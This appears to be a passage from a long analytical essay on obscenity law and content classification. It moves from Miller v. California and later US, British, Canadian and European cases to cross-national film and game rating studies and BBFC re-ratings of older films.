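The second condition limits the test to what Burger called "hard core" sexual conduct. His examples were patently offensive depictions of sexual acts, real or simulated, and of masturbation, excretory functions and lewd exhibition of the genitals. The third condition makes convictions easier than under *Memoirs*, because a trace of value no longer protects a work from being ruled obscene. Burger repeated an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf doesn't redeem an otherwise obscene book.

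Juries use community standards for the first two conditions. Burger thought the country was too big and diverse for a single national standard. In his view, the Constitution didn't require people in Maine or Mississippi to accept public depictions that people tolerated in Las Vegas or New York City. He answered Brennan's worry about frightened distributors by arguing that a national standard would keep material out of places that would have accepted it.

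The third condition doesn't mention the community. Burger's example was the medical textbook, which needs graphic pictures of anatomy to educate doctors. The value of the whole book therefore helps protect an explicit photograph in it, but the same photograph in an advertising brochure may not have that protection.

The Court saw nothing unconstitutional in different juries reaching different verdicts on the same material, since juries also differ over other crimes. Miller told the justices that a judge in Los Angeles County had already dismissed a prosecution over the same brochures. But that dismissal isn't clear evidence of a different local standard, because the prosecution had failed to present some of the evidence state law required.

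The opinion contains little evidence of how much communities differ. The expert on community standards at Miller's trial was a police officer who had conducted a statewide survey and had testified on the subject 26 times in the previous year. CARA's 2025 survey found little regional variation in American parents' views on sexual content in films, but parents' views on ordinary films are a poor guide to what adults thought of hard-core pornography in 1973.

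### Carnal Knowledge and the limits of local standards

Mike Nichols's film *Carnal Knowledge* follows two college friends who remain preoccupied with sex into middle age. It appeared on many lists of the ten best films of 1971. Police in Albany, Georgia, seized a copy in January 1972. A local jury convicted the cinema manager, Billy Jenkins, who received a $750 fine and a year's probation. Jenkins testified that the film had already played in 29 Georgia towns.

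The jury had reached its verdict before *Miller*, under instructions based on the more protective *Memoirs* test. A divided Georgia Supreme Court upheld the conviction eleven days after *Miller*. The state argued that obscenity was a question for the jury and that the jury had already decided it.

In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court watched the film and reversed the conviction because the film didn't meet the second condition of the Miller test. The film was about sex, and the audience understood when characters were having it, but during those scenes the camera didn't focus on their bodies or show the actors' genitals. Other scenes contained nudity, but nudity alone wasn't enough to meet the condition. Since a work must meet all three conditions to be obscene, the Court didn't have to decide whether the film appealed to prurient interest or had serious value.

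Under Justice William Rehnquist's opinion, a jury could not find a picture of a woman with a bare midriff obscene, even if the jurors were unanimous and correctly instructed. Communities can therefore disagree about sexual conduct of the kind listed in *Miller*, but they cannot extend the label to whatever offends them. The Court also held that a judge could tell jurors to apply "community standards" without specifying the community or its size.

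*Pope v. Illinois* (1987) dealt with the third condition. The trial judges had told jurors to judge the value of some magazines by the standards of ordinary adults in Illinois. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because a work's value doesn't depend on how many local people accept it. Jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work as a whole. This test doesn't depend on what most Americans think, although EBSCO's *Miller v. California and Paris Adult Theatre v. Slaton* describes it as a national standard. A reasonable person could recognise an experimental film as serious art even if a national majority saw no merit in it.

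### Brennan's objection and Burger's reply

On the day of the *Miller* ruling, the Court also decided a case about two adult cinemas in Atlanta. Their entrance had no pictures, and a sign warned visitors that they must be 21 and should stay away if nudity offended them. The trial judge thought these precautions made it lawful to show the films. Burger's majority disagreed and held that states could ban obscene films even if the only viewers were consenting adults.

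Brennan, who had written the Roth opinion, had by now given up on finding a definition. He argued that terms such as "prurient interest" and "serious literary value" depend too much on the experience and outlook of the person applying them, and that nobody could be certain material was obscene until five justices had declared it so. Sellers therefore had no fair notice of what the law banned, and they would avoid lawful material for fear of prosecution. The courts would also have to keep examining films and magazines one by one, and experience had shown that "almost every case is 'marginal'".

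Brennan considered a much clearer rule, under which states could ban any depiction or description of human sexual organs, whatever its manner or purpose. Sellers would know what they could legally sell, and most courts would reach the same verdict. But he found the rule "appallingly overbroad", because it would let states suppress a huge range of literature, science and art. A developer who uses NudeNet and counts every exposed genital area as unsafe applies a similar rule to images. The results may be consistent, but the rule is overbroad in the way Brennan described.

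He was also unimpressed by a more detailed visual rule. One federal appeals court had tried to draw the line at explicit sexual conduct, which apparently required it to distinguish pictures of one person from pictures of two, and sexual activity in progress from activity about to begin.

Brennan proposed limiting what governments could use the label for. He would have stopped them from banning sexual material for consenting adults, but left open how far they could restrict its distribution to children or its display to people who didn't want to see it.

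Burger replied that the law doesn't need "ultimate, god-like precision". He thought sellers would have fair notice because state law now had to define the forbidden sexual conduct. He also pointed out that Brennan's proposal would still let governments keep obscene material from children and unwilling adults. Someone would have to decide what counted as obscene for those purposes, and Brennan hadn't explained how to draw that line any more clearly.

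Burger was right that Brennan's proposal didn't remove the problem of definition, but it would have made mistakes less serious. If a court wrongly classified a film, Brennan's rule might require the exhibitor to put up a sign and check ages, while under Burger's the exhibitor could face prosecution and the film could disappear from the state's cinemas.

*Jenkins* supported part of Brennan's criticism, because a year after *Miller* the justices again had to watch a film to decide whether it was obscene. But unlike in the Redrup years, a majority now agreed on the test. The Miller test, as modified by *Pope*, is still the law.

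### A different test for children

The Court had already accepted, in the case of Sam Ginsberg, that a work could be legal to sell to adults but illegal to sell to children. Ginsberg had sold two magazines containing pictures of nude women to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines weren't obscene for adults, but New York law barred their sale to anyone under 17 if they appealed to minors' prurient interest, offended adults' standards of what was suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for minors.

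In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a law against selling minors sexual material that was obscene for them, even if it was not obscene for adults. Lawyers call this approach variable obscenity because it keeps the form of the adult test but applies it to a different audience. The same magazine can then have two correct labels, one for adults and one for minors, and a seller needs to know the customer's age to choose between them.

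A website has more trouble checking its customers' ages. Texas therefore passed a law in 2023 that requires some commercial sites to verify that every visitor from the state is an adult (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards*, 2025). The law applies only if more than one-third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. A site with 300 such images among 1,000 falls below the threshold. If the owner deletes 200 of the other images, the share rises to 37.5 per cent and the site has to check ages, though none of the 300 images has changed.

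*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned how much a law could inconvenience adults to protect children. The trial court blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision because minors have no right to material that is obscene for them. According to the Free Speech Center's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the appeals court therefore applied rational basis review, under which a law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

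The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three but applied a stricter test, intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion held that the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the Court should have used strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim. The majority's test was less demanding than the one the Court had applied in 2004 to a federal law with a similar purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes.

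The majority and the dissent both accepted that some material is protected for adults but not for minors, but the Texas law doesn't specify how a site should judge an individual image. To calculate its share of such material, a site has to apply a test for minors that uses community standards and considers the value of the whole work.

### Which community governs online material

A cinema manager in Albany can find out what people there think, but a website is available everywhere in the country, and federal appeals courts disagree about whose standards apply to it.

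In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), the Ninth Circuit considered the convictions of two men who had sent mass emails advertising pornographic websites. The court held that juries should apply a national standard when judging whether material distributed online or by email is obscene. It relied on concerns that several Supreme Court justices had raised in 2002 about applying local standards to the internet. It still upheld the convictions, because the law had been unclear at the time of trial.

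The Eleventh Circuit declined to follow that ruling in *United States v. Little* (2010). Paul Little, a pornography producer, was based in California, but prosecutors charged him in Tampa, where federal agents had obtained his films. The court approved instructions for jurors to apply the standards of central Florida. Its opinion was unpublished and so is not binding precedent, but the two courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the question.

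Local standards can give the strictest communities a great deal of influence. Suppose a film has a 2 per cent chance of conviction in each of the 94 federal court districts, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one district would convict is 1 − 0.98^94, or about 85 per cent. The real risk would be lower because standards in different districts are related, but a cautious publisher would still focus on the strictest ones.

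A national standard removes this problem but brings back Warren's objection that nobody can prove what the standard is. Jurors in Tampa would have to estimate the views of people in places they may never have visited, and would probably rely partly on their own.

### British and Canadian tests based on harm

American juries don't have to find that obscene material harms anyone. In *Roth*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors needn't prove any effect on behaviour. In 1973 Chief Justice Burger conceded that no conclusive evidence linked obscene material to antisocial behaviour, but allowed legislatures to assume a link. Justice Brennan cited the 1970 report of a presidential commission, which found no evidence that explicit material played a significant role in causing crime. Britain and Canada have tried to make harm part of the test.

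The UK's Obscene Publications Act 1959 keeps the words "deprave and corrupt" from Hicklin but changes the audience. An article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, would tend to deprave and corrupt the people who are likely, in all the circumstances, to see or read it. If the article consists of several distinct items, such as the contributions to a magazine, one obscene item makes the article obscene.

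The outcome of an obscenity trial can depend on who is likely to see the material. In *R v Clayton and Halsey* (1962), two shopkeepers had sold indecent photographs to experienced police officers, who testified that such pictures no longer affected them. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the convictions for publishing the photographs because the only proven viewers were officers whom the photographs couldn't corrupt. It upheld a separate conviction for conspiracy, since the men had intended to sell to other customers. In 1964 Parliament made it an offence to possess obscene articles for sale, which removed most of the need to prove a sale to a corruptible buyer.

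The Act also provides a public good defence. Publishing an obscene article is lawful if the defendant proves that publication serves the public good through science, literature, art, learning or other matters of general concern. Both sides can call experts on the article's merits. Films have had a similar but slightly narrower defence since 1977.

British jurors may have to decide both whether a work is likely to corrupt its audience and whether its merits justify publishing it anyway. Under *Miller*, by contrast, a work with serious value isn't obscene. The British approach allows a work to be both harmful and worth publishing, but a verdict doesn't always reveal the jury's reasoning. The jury that acquitted Penguin Books over *Lady Chatterley's Lover* in 1960, after hearing 35 defence witnesses, didn't say whether it thought the novel was harmless or thought its merits outweighed the harm.

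"Deprave and corrupt" refers to a person's moral state, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a reader went on to do anything. Moral corruption remains hard to measure, and British prosecutors have changed their policy on which material they take to court, though the wording has stayed the same.

The Supreme Court of Canada gave a more specific account of harm in *R v Butler* (1992), a case about a video shop in Winnipeg. Canadian criminal law banned the "undue exploitation of sex". Justice John Sopinka interpreted this by dividing sexual material into three classes:

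- Explicit sex with violence is almost always undue.
- Explicit sex without violence that is degrading or dehumanising is undue if it creates a substantial risk of harm.
- Other explicit sex is generally lawful, unless the producers used children.

Harm here meant that the material might make people more likely to act antisocially, for example by mistreating women. If a work fell into a forbidden class, the court then had to decide whether the sexual content was necessary to a serious artistic purpose, and to resolve any doubt in favour of free expression.

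The judgment kept the community in the test. Since scientific evidence on harm was inconclusive, courts were to ask what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing, and to expect less tolerance as the risk of harm increased. Community tolerance became a way of estimating harm, which is reasonable if tolerance reflects the real risk, but the estimate will be wrong if tolerance mainly reflects disgust or prejudice.

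Little Sister's, a Vancouver bookshop serving gay and lesbian customers, presented evidence of that problem. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Canada found that customs officers had unfairly targeted the shop's imports, but it kept the *Butler* test and blamed the way officials had applied it. In *R v Labaye* (2005), a case about a sex club rather than pictures, the Court moved further from the community tolerance standard and required proof of a significant risk of specific kinds of harm.

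A court cannot apply either country's test by looking at an image alone. Under the 1959 Act, it must consider the likely audience and, if the defendant raises the defence, judge the image's merit. Under *Butler*, it must judge whether the image is degrading, which can depend on the story around it, and estimate its effect on viewers.

### The exception for sexual images of children

American law treats sexual images of real children differently. Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookshop owner, sold an undercover officer two films showing young boys in sexual acts. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscene material but convicted him under a New York law that banned distributing sexual performances by children under 16, whether or not they were obscene.

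In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), all nine justices voted to uphold that law. Justice Byron White explained in the majority opinion that making such images involves the sexual abuse of a child. The images are a permanent record of the abuse, and circulating them adds to the harm. Selling them also gives people a financial reason to produce more. White thought that allowing such material had extremely little value, and that a film-maker who needed the scene for a serious purpose could use an adult who looked younger.

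The decision removed most of the Miller test for this material. The state doesn't have to prove that the material appeals to anyone's prurient interest or is patently offensive, and jurors don't have to consider the work as a whole. White reasoned that whether a work appeals to the average person's prurient interest has no bearing on whether a child was harmed in making it. That harm remains even if the abusive scene is part of a serious film or the local community tolerates it.

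Where someone keeps the material also matters less. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court protected the private possession of obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that protection to sexual images of children, partly because punishing possession could reduce demand for them.

Context still matters under *Ferber*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested in the case that a state might have to exempt certain medical or educational pictures, because they might not involve the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The definition of the banned conduct also matters because, as White noted, nudity alone is protected expression.

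The reasoning depends on a real child being involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, including images made entirely by computer, because making them didn't necessarily involve a victim. Governments can still prosecute people over such images if the images are obscene under the *Miller* test. Two images that look identical can therefore fall under different tests depending on how they were made.

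Even for images covered by *Ferber*, the pixels may not be enough to determine the label, because an older teenager can look like an adult. But the missing information is the person's age when the image was made, which stays the same wherever the image is posted or sold and whoever sees it.

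## The same work judged in different countries

American appeals courts disagree about whether Tampa and California should share one standard for obscenity online. National film boards allow a cleaner comparison because they often rate the same film within a few months of one another. The work x and the date t barely change, so most of the difference between two ratings should come from the community g or from the categories each board can use.

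### Blue Is the Warmest Colour

Abdellatif Kechiche's *Blue Is the Warmest Colour* (2013), which won the main prize at Cannes, follows a love affair between two young women for nearly three hours. Its sex scenes are simulated but long and realistic. Four countries rated it as follows:

- France barred only children under 12, and required a warning that several realistic sex scenes could shock young viewers.
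- The United States gave it an NC-17 for explicit sexual content.
- The UK gave it an 18. The BBFC's *Blue Is The Warmest Colour* entry lists "strong sex and very strong language".
- Australia gave it an R18+ for "high impact sex scenes". Australian Classification's *La vie d'Adele* entry puts the nudity and language at strong impact, the themes at moderate and the violence at mild.

A 16-year-old could therefore watch the film in Paris but not in London. A British 16-year-old who wrote the blog Death Books and Tea complained about being barred from it when 12-year-olds could see the violence in *Catching Fire*.

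The four countries disagreed only about viewers aged 12 to 17. All of them would have turned away an unaccompanied 11-year-old and admitted a 25-year-old. They also seem to have agreed about what was on the screen, since the French warning and the British and Australian descriptors all single out the sex.

In France, several parents and Promouvoir, which Blocman describes as a traditionalist Roman Catholic association, asked judges to annul the licence for *La Vie d'Adèle* because it let minors see the film (Blocman, 2016, *Contested classification licence for 'La Vie d'Adèle'*). A Paris court refused in 2014, but the appeal court sided with them in December 2015. It thought the staging of one sex scene left young viewers unable to distance themselves from what they saw. French courts had already withdrawn the licences of *Love*, *Saw 3D* and *Nymphomaniac* (Blocman, 2016, *Classification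 licence for 'La Vie d'Adèle' withdrawn*).

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2016), overturned that ruling in September 2016. It accepted that the scenes were undeniably realistic, but found that they contained no violence, weren't filmed in a degrading way, and fitted the film's story of a passionate relationship. It also gave weight to the warning, and sent the case back to the appeal court. The two courts judged the same scenes under the same law, and differed mainly over how much the rest of the film should count.

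### Baise-moi in France and Australia

*Baise-moi* (2000), by Virginie Despentes and Coralie Trinh Thi, is about two women who rob and kill people on a road trip after a group of men rape one of them. Some of the sex is real. Leenders and Eliashberg (2011) recount in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* that the French minister first barred under-16s from seeing the film, and that the press argued over whether it was sick or artistic.

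In June 2000, again at Promouvoir's request, the Conseil d'État annulled the licence for *Baise-moi*. France then had no ordinary rating above 16, only the X list, which confined pornographic and extremely violent films to specialised cinemas and taxed them heavily. The court thought *Baise-moi* belonged on that list. In 2001 the government restored an ordinary under-18 rating, and the film returned to cinemas under it. The film's status changed twice in little more than a year, partly because the scale had lacked a category for it.

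The new rating covered films with unsimulated sex or very great violence whose style and theme didn't justify putting them on the X list, and the courts applied it strictly. When they barred under-18s from Gaspar Noé's *Love* in 2015, the culture minister, Fleur Pellerin, questioned whether such bans should be automatic, according to the European legal newsletter IRIS. She wanted ratings to take more account of each work. The government dropped the automatic rule in 2017.

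In October 2001, Australia's Classification Board passed the uncut version of *Baise-moi* at R18+ by six votes to five, according to a critical press release on the news site Scoop. The attorney-general asked a separate review board to reconsider. Four weeks after the film opened, that board's four members unanimously withdrew the rating, which made the film illegal to show, Screen Daily reported. By then, about 50,000 people had seen it in cinemas, according to Refused Classification's *Censorship of Baise-moi (2000)*.

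The Classification Review Board's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2002) shows why the film fit neither of two Australian categories. X18+ allowed real sex, but no violence. R18+ allowed strong violence, but its guideline on sex was "simulation, yes – the real thing, no". No category allowed a film to combine real sex with strong violence, although adults could legally watch each separately.

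The review board also found that the film had "significant cultural merit" and praised its plot, acting and music, but still refused to classify it. Under the *Miller* test in American law, a work found to have serious artistic value is not obscene.

The two Australian boards described a close-up of penetration in the rape scene differently. The first thought the scene's bleak, documentary style detached the shot from the violence around it. The second held that the penetration was itself the rape, and so an act of violence.

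### How boards weigh sex, violence and language

Disputed films are a biased sample, because people rarely go to court over ratings they accept. Several researchers have instead compared large numbers of ratings with measures of the films' content.

Price, Palsson and Gentile (2014) used more than 1,000 films to estimate how heavily each country weighs sex, violence and profanity when it gives a film a mature rating. Among English-speaking countries, the United States put the most weight on profanity and the least on violence. Across all the countries, the United States and Asian countries put the most weight on sex, while Scandinavian countries put the least weight on sex and the most on violence.

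Price and his co-authors find the American pattern puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence. The pattern is less puzzling if CARA follows parents' values rather than research on harm, as it says it does.

Their content scores came from Screen It and Kids-in-Mind, two American review sites for parents. American reviewers decided what counted as sexual or violent in every film, so the scores could miss content that matters mainly to viewers elsewhere. Even counts of swear words can be uncertain. In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) checked the Kids-in-Mind counts against English subtitles but didn't require the two to match, because a bleeped word, a gesture or a different subtitle file could explain a mismatch.

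A later and larger comparison by the film researcher Stephen Follows found a similar pattern. *Which countries care most about violence in movies* uses ratings from 44 countries for 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. It measures how closely each country's ratings rose with the amount of violence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. *Which countries care most about sex in movies?* does the same for sexual content.

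| Country | Correlation of ratings with violence | Correlation of ratings with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Denmark | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| UK | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Singapore | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Squaring the correlation between a type of content and the ratings gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with that content. In Sweden that share is about 50 per cent for violence and under 3 per cent for sex. In Singapore it is 14 per cent for violence and 31 per cent for sex.

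These figures are cruder than regression weights because they don't separate the effect of violence from the effects of other things violent films tend to contain. Follows also built his content measures partly from information published by the boards, so the measures aren't fully independent of the ratings. Some countries may also have rated cut versions of some films, though he doubts this affects the overall result much.

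Leenders and Eliashberg studied mostly Hollywood films released in nine countries between 1996 and 2000, and converted each rating into a minimum age. On average across the countries, violence raised the age by about 3.0 years, gore by 2.6 and sex by 1.7. The effects of nudity and language were smaller and not statistically clear. These averages don't show how the effect of each kind of content differed between countries.

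The same films nevertheless received very different ratings. For 93 films shown in both countries, the average minimum age was 14.04 in the United States and 1.55 in France. The French figure is doubtful, because Leenders and Eliashberg also report that France passed 66 per cent of films for all ages. The lowest French age limit is 12, so the other 34 per cent would bring the average to at least 4.1. The two figures can't both describe the same set of films, but by either one France was far more lenient than the United States.

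They also found that boards with experts in child health, psychology or sociology set age ratings about eight years lower than boards without them. Only France and Italy had such boards, and they were the two most lenient countries on average. The study covered nine countries and used six variables to describe their boards and cultures, so it is hard to separate the influence of experts from anything else France and Italy have in common.

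Nayeem and colleagues studied a more recent sample of 1,012 films, each rated in all ten countries they chose. Among the films they used for testing, the most common rating covered 72 per cent in France, 49 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Brazil. They asked nine language models to predict the ratings from subtitles alone. For France, eight did worse than a program that always guessed the most common French rating, and 95 per cent of the wrong predictions were too strict.

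### Testing for a common scale

A defender of the single label could accept all these differences and still argue that harm is a property of the film. If so, every board measures the same quantity, h(x), and boards differ only in how much of it they allow at each age. A strict board would give many films higher age ratings than a lenient one would, but no two boards would rank two films in opposite orders.

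Two examples from Leenders and Eliashberg contradict this. Australia recommended the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding* for viewers aged 15 and over and gave the monster film *Godzilla* a PG, which they count as an age of 10. Sweden passed the comedy for all ages and set a minimum age of 11 for *Godzilla*. The United States gave both films a PG-13. Australia therefore rated the comedy as the stronger film and Sweden rated it as the milder one, which could not happen if the two countries differed only in where they set thresholds on a single scale.

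The correlations suggest a general pattern, though the two films alone could be a coincidence. If Swedish ratings follow violence and Singaporean ratings follow sex, Sweden should often rate a violent film more strictly than a sexual one, and Singapore should often do the opposite. A model of national ratings therefore needs at least a separate score for each kind of content, with weights that depend on the country.

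Countries also agree a good deal. In all 44, films with more sex or more violence tend to get stricter ratings. The English-speaking countries are close on average. For 135 films shown in both countries, the mean age rating was 13.91 in the United States and 12.81 in the UK. For 156 films, it was 13.94 in the United States and 13.07 in Australia, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Averages can hide disagreements over individual films, as *My Best Friend's Wedding* shows, but using British ratings in Australia would probably produce far fewer mistakes than using American ratings in France.

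Countries agree most about sexual images of real children. More than 170 have joined a UN protocol, adopted in 2000, that requires them to criminalize producing and distributing such images. Their laws still differ on drawings and other images that involve no real child.

Rating studies provide little evidence about other extreme material. Nayeem and colleagues kept only films with a valid rating in all ten countries, which would normally exclude any film that one country had refused to classify. Most of the films in these samples are mainstream releases that distributors expected to show widely.

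### Handyside, Müller and the majority's morals

The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide what to do when countries disagree about whether to allow a book. *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex, had appeared in many European countries when London police seized more than a thousand copies in 1971. A court convicted the British publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws. He argued before the European Court that the ban couldn't be necessary in a democratic society if so many other democracies allowed the book. Even authorities in Northern Ireland had taken no action against it.

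In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Handyside by thirteen votes to one. It found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of its member states, and thought national authorities were better placed to judge what their own societies required. It therefore left them a "margin of appreciation", some room to decide for themselves under the Court's supervision. The Court also held that free expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

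In *Müller v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court applied this reasoning to pictures. Josef Felix Müller had painted three large canvases of sexual acts, some involving animals, for an exhibition in Fribourg that was free and open to all ages. A father complained about his daughter's reaction. Swiss courts fined Müller and the organisers and confiscated the paintings, which he got back only in 1988. Müller had shown similar work elsewhere in Switzerland and abroad, but the European Court held that the authorities in Fribourg could still reach their own view.

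In both rulings, the judges were deciding who should set the standard, not whether the national decision was morally correct. They found that a court in Strasbourg should usually leave that choice to the state. They also observed that European countries had no shared standard, which is good evidence that the countries disagreed but doesn't settle whether some of them were mistaken.

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that this deference is inappropriate when a majority restricts a minority's rights. In practice, "community standards" are usually the majority's standards. A minority that is always outvoted at home may have only an international court to turn to, and that court then defers to the institutions the majority controls.

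A Lithuanian case shows how an age label can do this kind of harm. Neringa Dangvydė Macatė wrote a children's book of fairy tales, two of which featured same-sex couples. The publisher suspended distribution after complaints, and later resumed it with a warning that the book might be harmful to children under 14. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), the Court held unanimously that these measures violated her freedom of expression, because they were meant to keep children from seeing same-sex relationships as equal to different-sex ones. The label may well have matched what many Lithuanian parents thought, but the Court did not accept that as a reason for it.

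### Describing the content before judging it

Boards in different countries could disagree about a rating and still share a description of the content. The Dutch Kijkwijzer system, which began in 2001, separates the description from the rating. A trained coder at the broadcaster or distributor watches the film and answers fixed questions about what it shows, such as whether the violence is realistic and how serious the injuries are. Software, rather than the coder, then uses the answers to assign one of seven ratings, from all ages to 18, and symbols for content such as violence, fear, sex and coarse language. A supervising institute checks samples of the coders' work and handles complaints.

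For *The Protection of Minors Against Harmful Media Content in Europe*, Büttner (2005) interviewed leading classifiers in several countries and concluded that national differences looked too great for a joint European approach. But Belgium's language communities agreed to adopt Kijkwijzer for cinemas in 2019, according to IRIS, although German rules apply to some films there. Belgium adopted the Dutch age limits along with the questions, so it chose to share Dutch judgements too. British parents may be less willing to do that. In research published by the BBFC, which has an interest in the answer, 82 per cent wanted services available in the UK to use ratings that reflect British sensitivities and values.

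Rating authorities set up the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) for digital games and apps. According to IARC, a developer fills in one questionnaire, and the system uses each region's own rules to assign an age rating and content descriptors for that region. IARC says it has rated more than 19 million games and apps.

Suppose a game's only notable content is a casino where players bet pretend money. The developer answers yes to the question about simulated gambling and no to those about violence, sex, drugs and language. The North American board says games rated Teen, for ages 13 and up, may contain simulated gambling. Australia has required an R18+ rating for it since September 2024. The same answers can therefore produce a Teen rating in Chicago and an adults-only rating in Sydney.

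The questionnaire gives a description d(x) of a work x, and each region g applies its own rule r_g to that description, which gives the label y = r_g(d(x)). A region can apply a new rule to the stored answers, as with the BBFC's Mira records, but only if the questionnaire asked about the relevant feature.

Real examples are harder to interpret. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023) describes an app rated USK 16 in Germany and PEGI 12, a rating from the European games system, in Australia. It treats the two ratings as clearly inconsistent, because a USK 16 app may contain realistic violence and explicit language that PEGI 12 rules out. But the USK 16 rating doesn't show that this app contains either. The German rules may have treated a milder feature more strictly, or one of the ratings may have been wrong.

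Different questionnaires can also produce different ratings within one country. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) found that in Australia, *The Sims FreePlay* is rated R18+ on Google Play, which uses IARC, but 15+ on Apple's App Store, which has its own questionnaire. Google Play cites simulated gambling and in-game purchases, while Apple lists sexual content, nudity, alcohol and tobacco, among other things.

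Both stores rely on developers to describe their own products, and Denipitiyage and colleagues warn that some developers may under-report sensitive content to reach younger users. IARC's member authorities monitor the ratings and correct mistakes, but usually after the app has gone on sale.

People answering honestly can also give different answers. The two Australian boards that rated *Baise-moi* disagreed about whether a single shot showed violence. With a questionnaire, one coder would have had to answer yes or no, and every country's rating would have depended on that answer.

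## How standards for films and images shift over time

Comparisons between countries change the community g and keep the date t almost constant. To vary the date instead, we can compare the same board's decisions on the same film decades apart, which keeps the film and the country constant.

In the strict sense, drift is a change over time in the standard that people apply to the same content. Critics also complain of drift, or "ratings creep", when films with a given rating become more violent over the years, or when someone who watches violent films for a living stops being shocked by them. Any of these three changes could lead a parent to think that PG-13 films are rougher than they used to be. A change in the standard shows up when an old film gets a new label, a change in content when new films differ from old ones with the same label, and a change in the judge when one person answers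 differently after seeing more material.

### The BBFC's 2023 consultation

The BBFC revises its guidelines every four to five years after asking the public about its ratings. In 2023, the research agency We Are Family consulted 12,000 people across the UK, according to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*. The agency ran an online survey, focus groups, film screenings and parties where teenagers watched films together. It tested scenes of sexual violence in a separate online community, where people could discuss them more openly. The research used 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips.

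The board was particularly interested in borderline cases, such as a scene that could be a 15 or an 18, as its chief executive explains in Austin (2024), *Changing with the times*. Participants said which rating they would choose and why. For borderline violence they regularly chose the higher one if the scene was intense, dark in tone, bloody or sadistic. The guidelines that took effect in May 2024 became stricter on some content and more lenient on other content:

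| Content | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Particularly intense or distressing violence | May need a higher rating, at any level |
| Long, detailed or rough sex scenes on the border of 12A and 15 | More likely to get a 15 |
| Insults with sexual or misogynistic overtones, such as "bitch" | May need a higher rating; some words move from PG to 12A |
| Sex references on the border of 15 and 18, especially comic ones | More likely to get a 15 |
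| Cannabis use that is infrequent and neither detailed nor glamorised | More acceptable at 12A |
| Solvent misuse | Treated less strictly |

On sex alone, the board became stricter about what a 12A film could show and more relaxed about what characters in a 15 could say. An earlier revision, in 2014, did something similar with swearing. Prosser (2014) reports in *British Board of Film Classification Publishes New Classification Guidelines* that the public wanted the board to be stricter about language at U and more flexible about very strong language at 15. Neither revision shows society simply becoming more or less permissive.

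It is harder to tell how much public opinion had changed. Suicide and self-harm rose to second place among people's concerns, behind sexual violence, but Austin calls the changes to the guidelines "relatively minimal". The previous consultation, described in BBFC (2019), involved 10,091 interviews in 2018. Changes to the questionnaire had already limited how many answers the researchers could compare with those from 2013. People practising a religion, who tend to have stronger views about lenient ratings, also fell from 29 per cent of the film viewers sampled in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2018. The researchers thought this might partly explain why attitudes seemed more liberal.

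For anyone using the ratings, the change matters more than its cause. A film on one of these borders could get a different rating in 2025 than it would have got in 2023, even if public opinion had barely changed.

### Films that came back for a new rating

The BBFC reconsiders an old film only if a distributor submits it again, usually for a cinema re-release or a new disc. Officers then apply the current guidelines. Ten well-known films have changed category this way:

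| Film | Earlier rating | New rating | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Empire Strikes Back* | U | PG | 2020 |
| *Watership Down* | U | PG | 2022 |
| *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* | U | PG | 2022 |
| *Mary Poppins* | U | PG | 2024 |
| *Rocky* | PG | 12A | 2020 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | PG | 12A | 2020 |
| *Jurassic Park* | PG | 12A | 2023 |
| *School of Rock* | PG | 12A | 2023 |
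| *The Karate Kid* | 15 | 12A | 2020 |
| *Fight Club* | 18 | 15 | By 2024 |

The animated film *Watership Down* follows a group of rabbits searching for a new home, and some of them die bloodily on the way. The BBFC rated it U in 1978. The board's *Watership Down* case study quotes an examiner who defended that rating in 1987. The examiner thought animation made the violence less realistic, and that the film "could not seriously trouble" children "once the spell of the story is broken". Parents continued to complain for years. The board has used the PG category only since 1982, which might help explain the original U, but not why the board chose U again in 1987 and 2013. In 2022 the board raised the rating to PG for mild violence, threat, brief bloody images and language.

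In February 2024, the British Board of Film Classification raised *Mary Poppins* from U to PG because of one word. Admiral Boom, an elderly neighbour, twice says "Hottentots", an old and now insulting name for the Khoekhoe people of southern Africa. The second time, he is shouting about chimney sweeps with soot on their faces. Nobody in the film objects, so under the board's rule on discriminatory language, the film could no longer be rated U.

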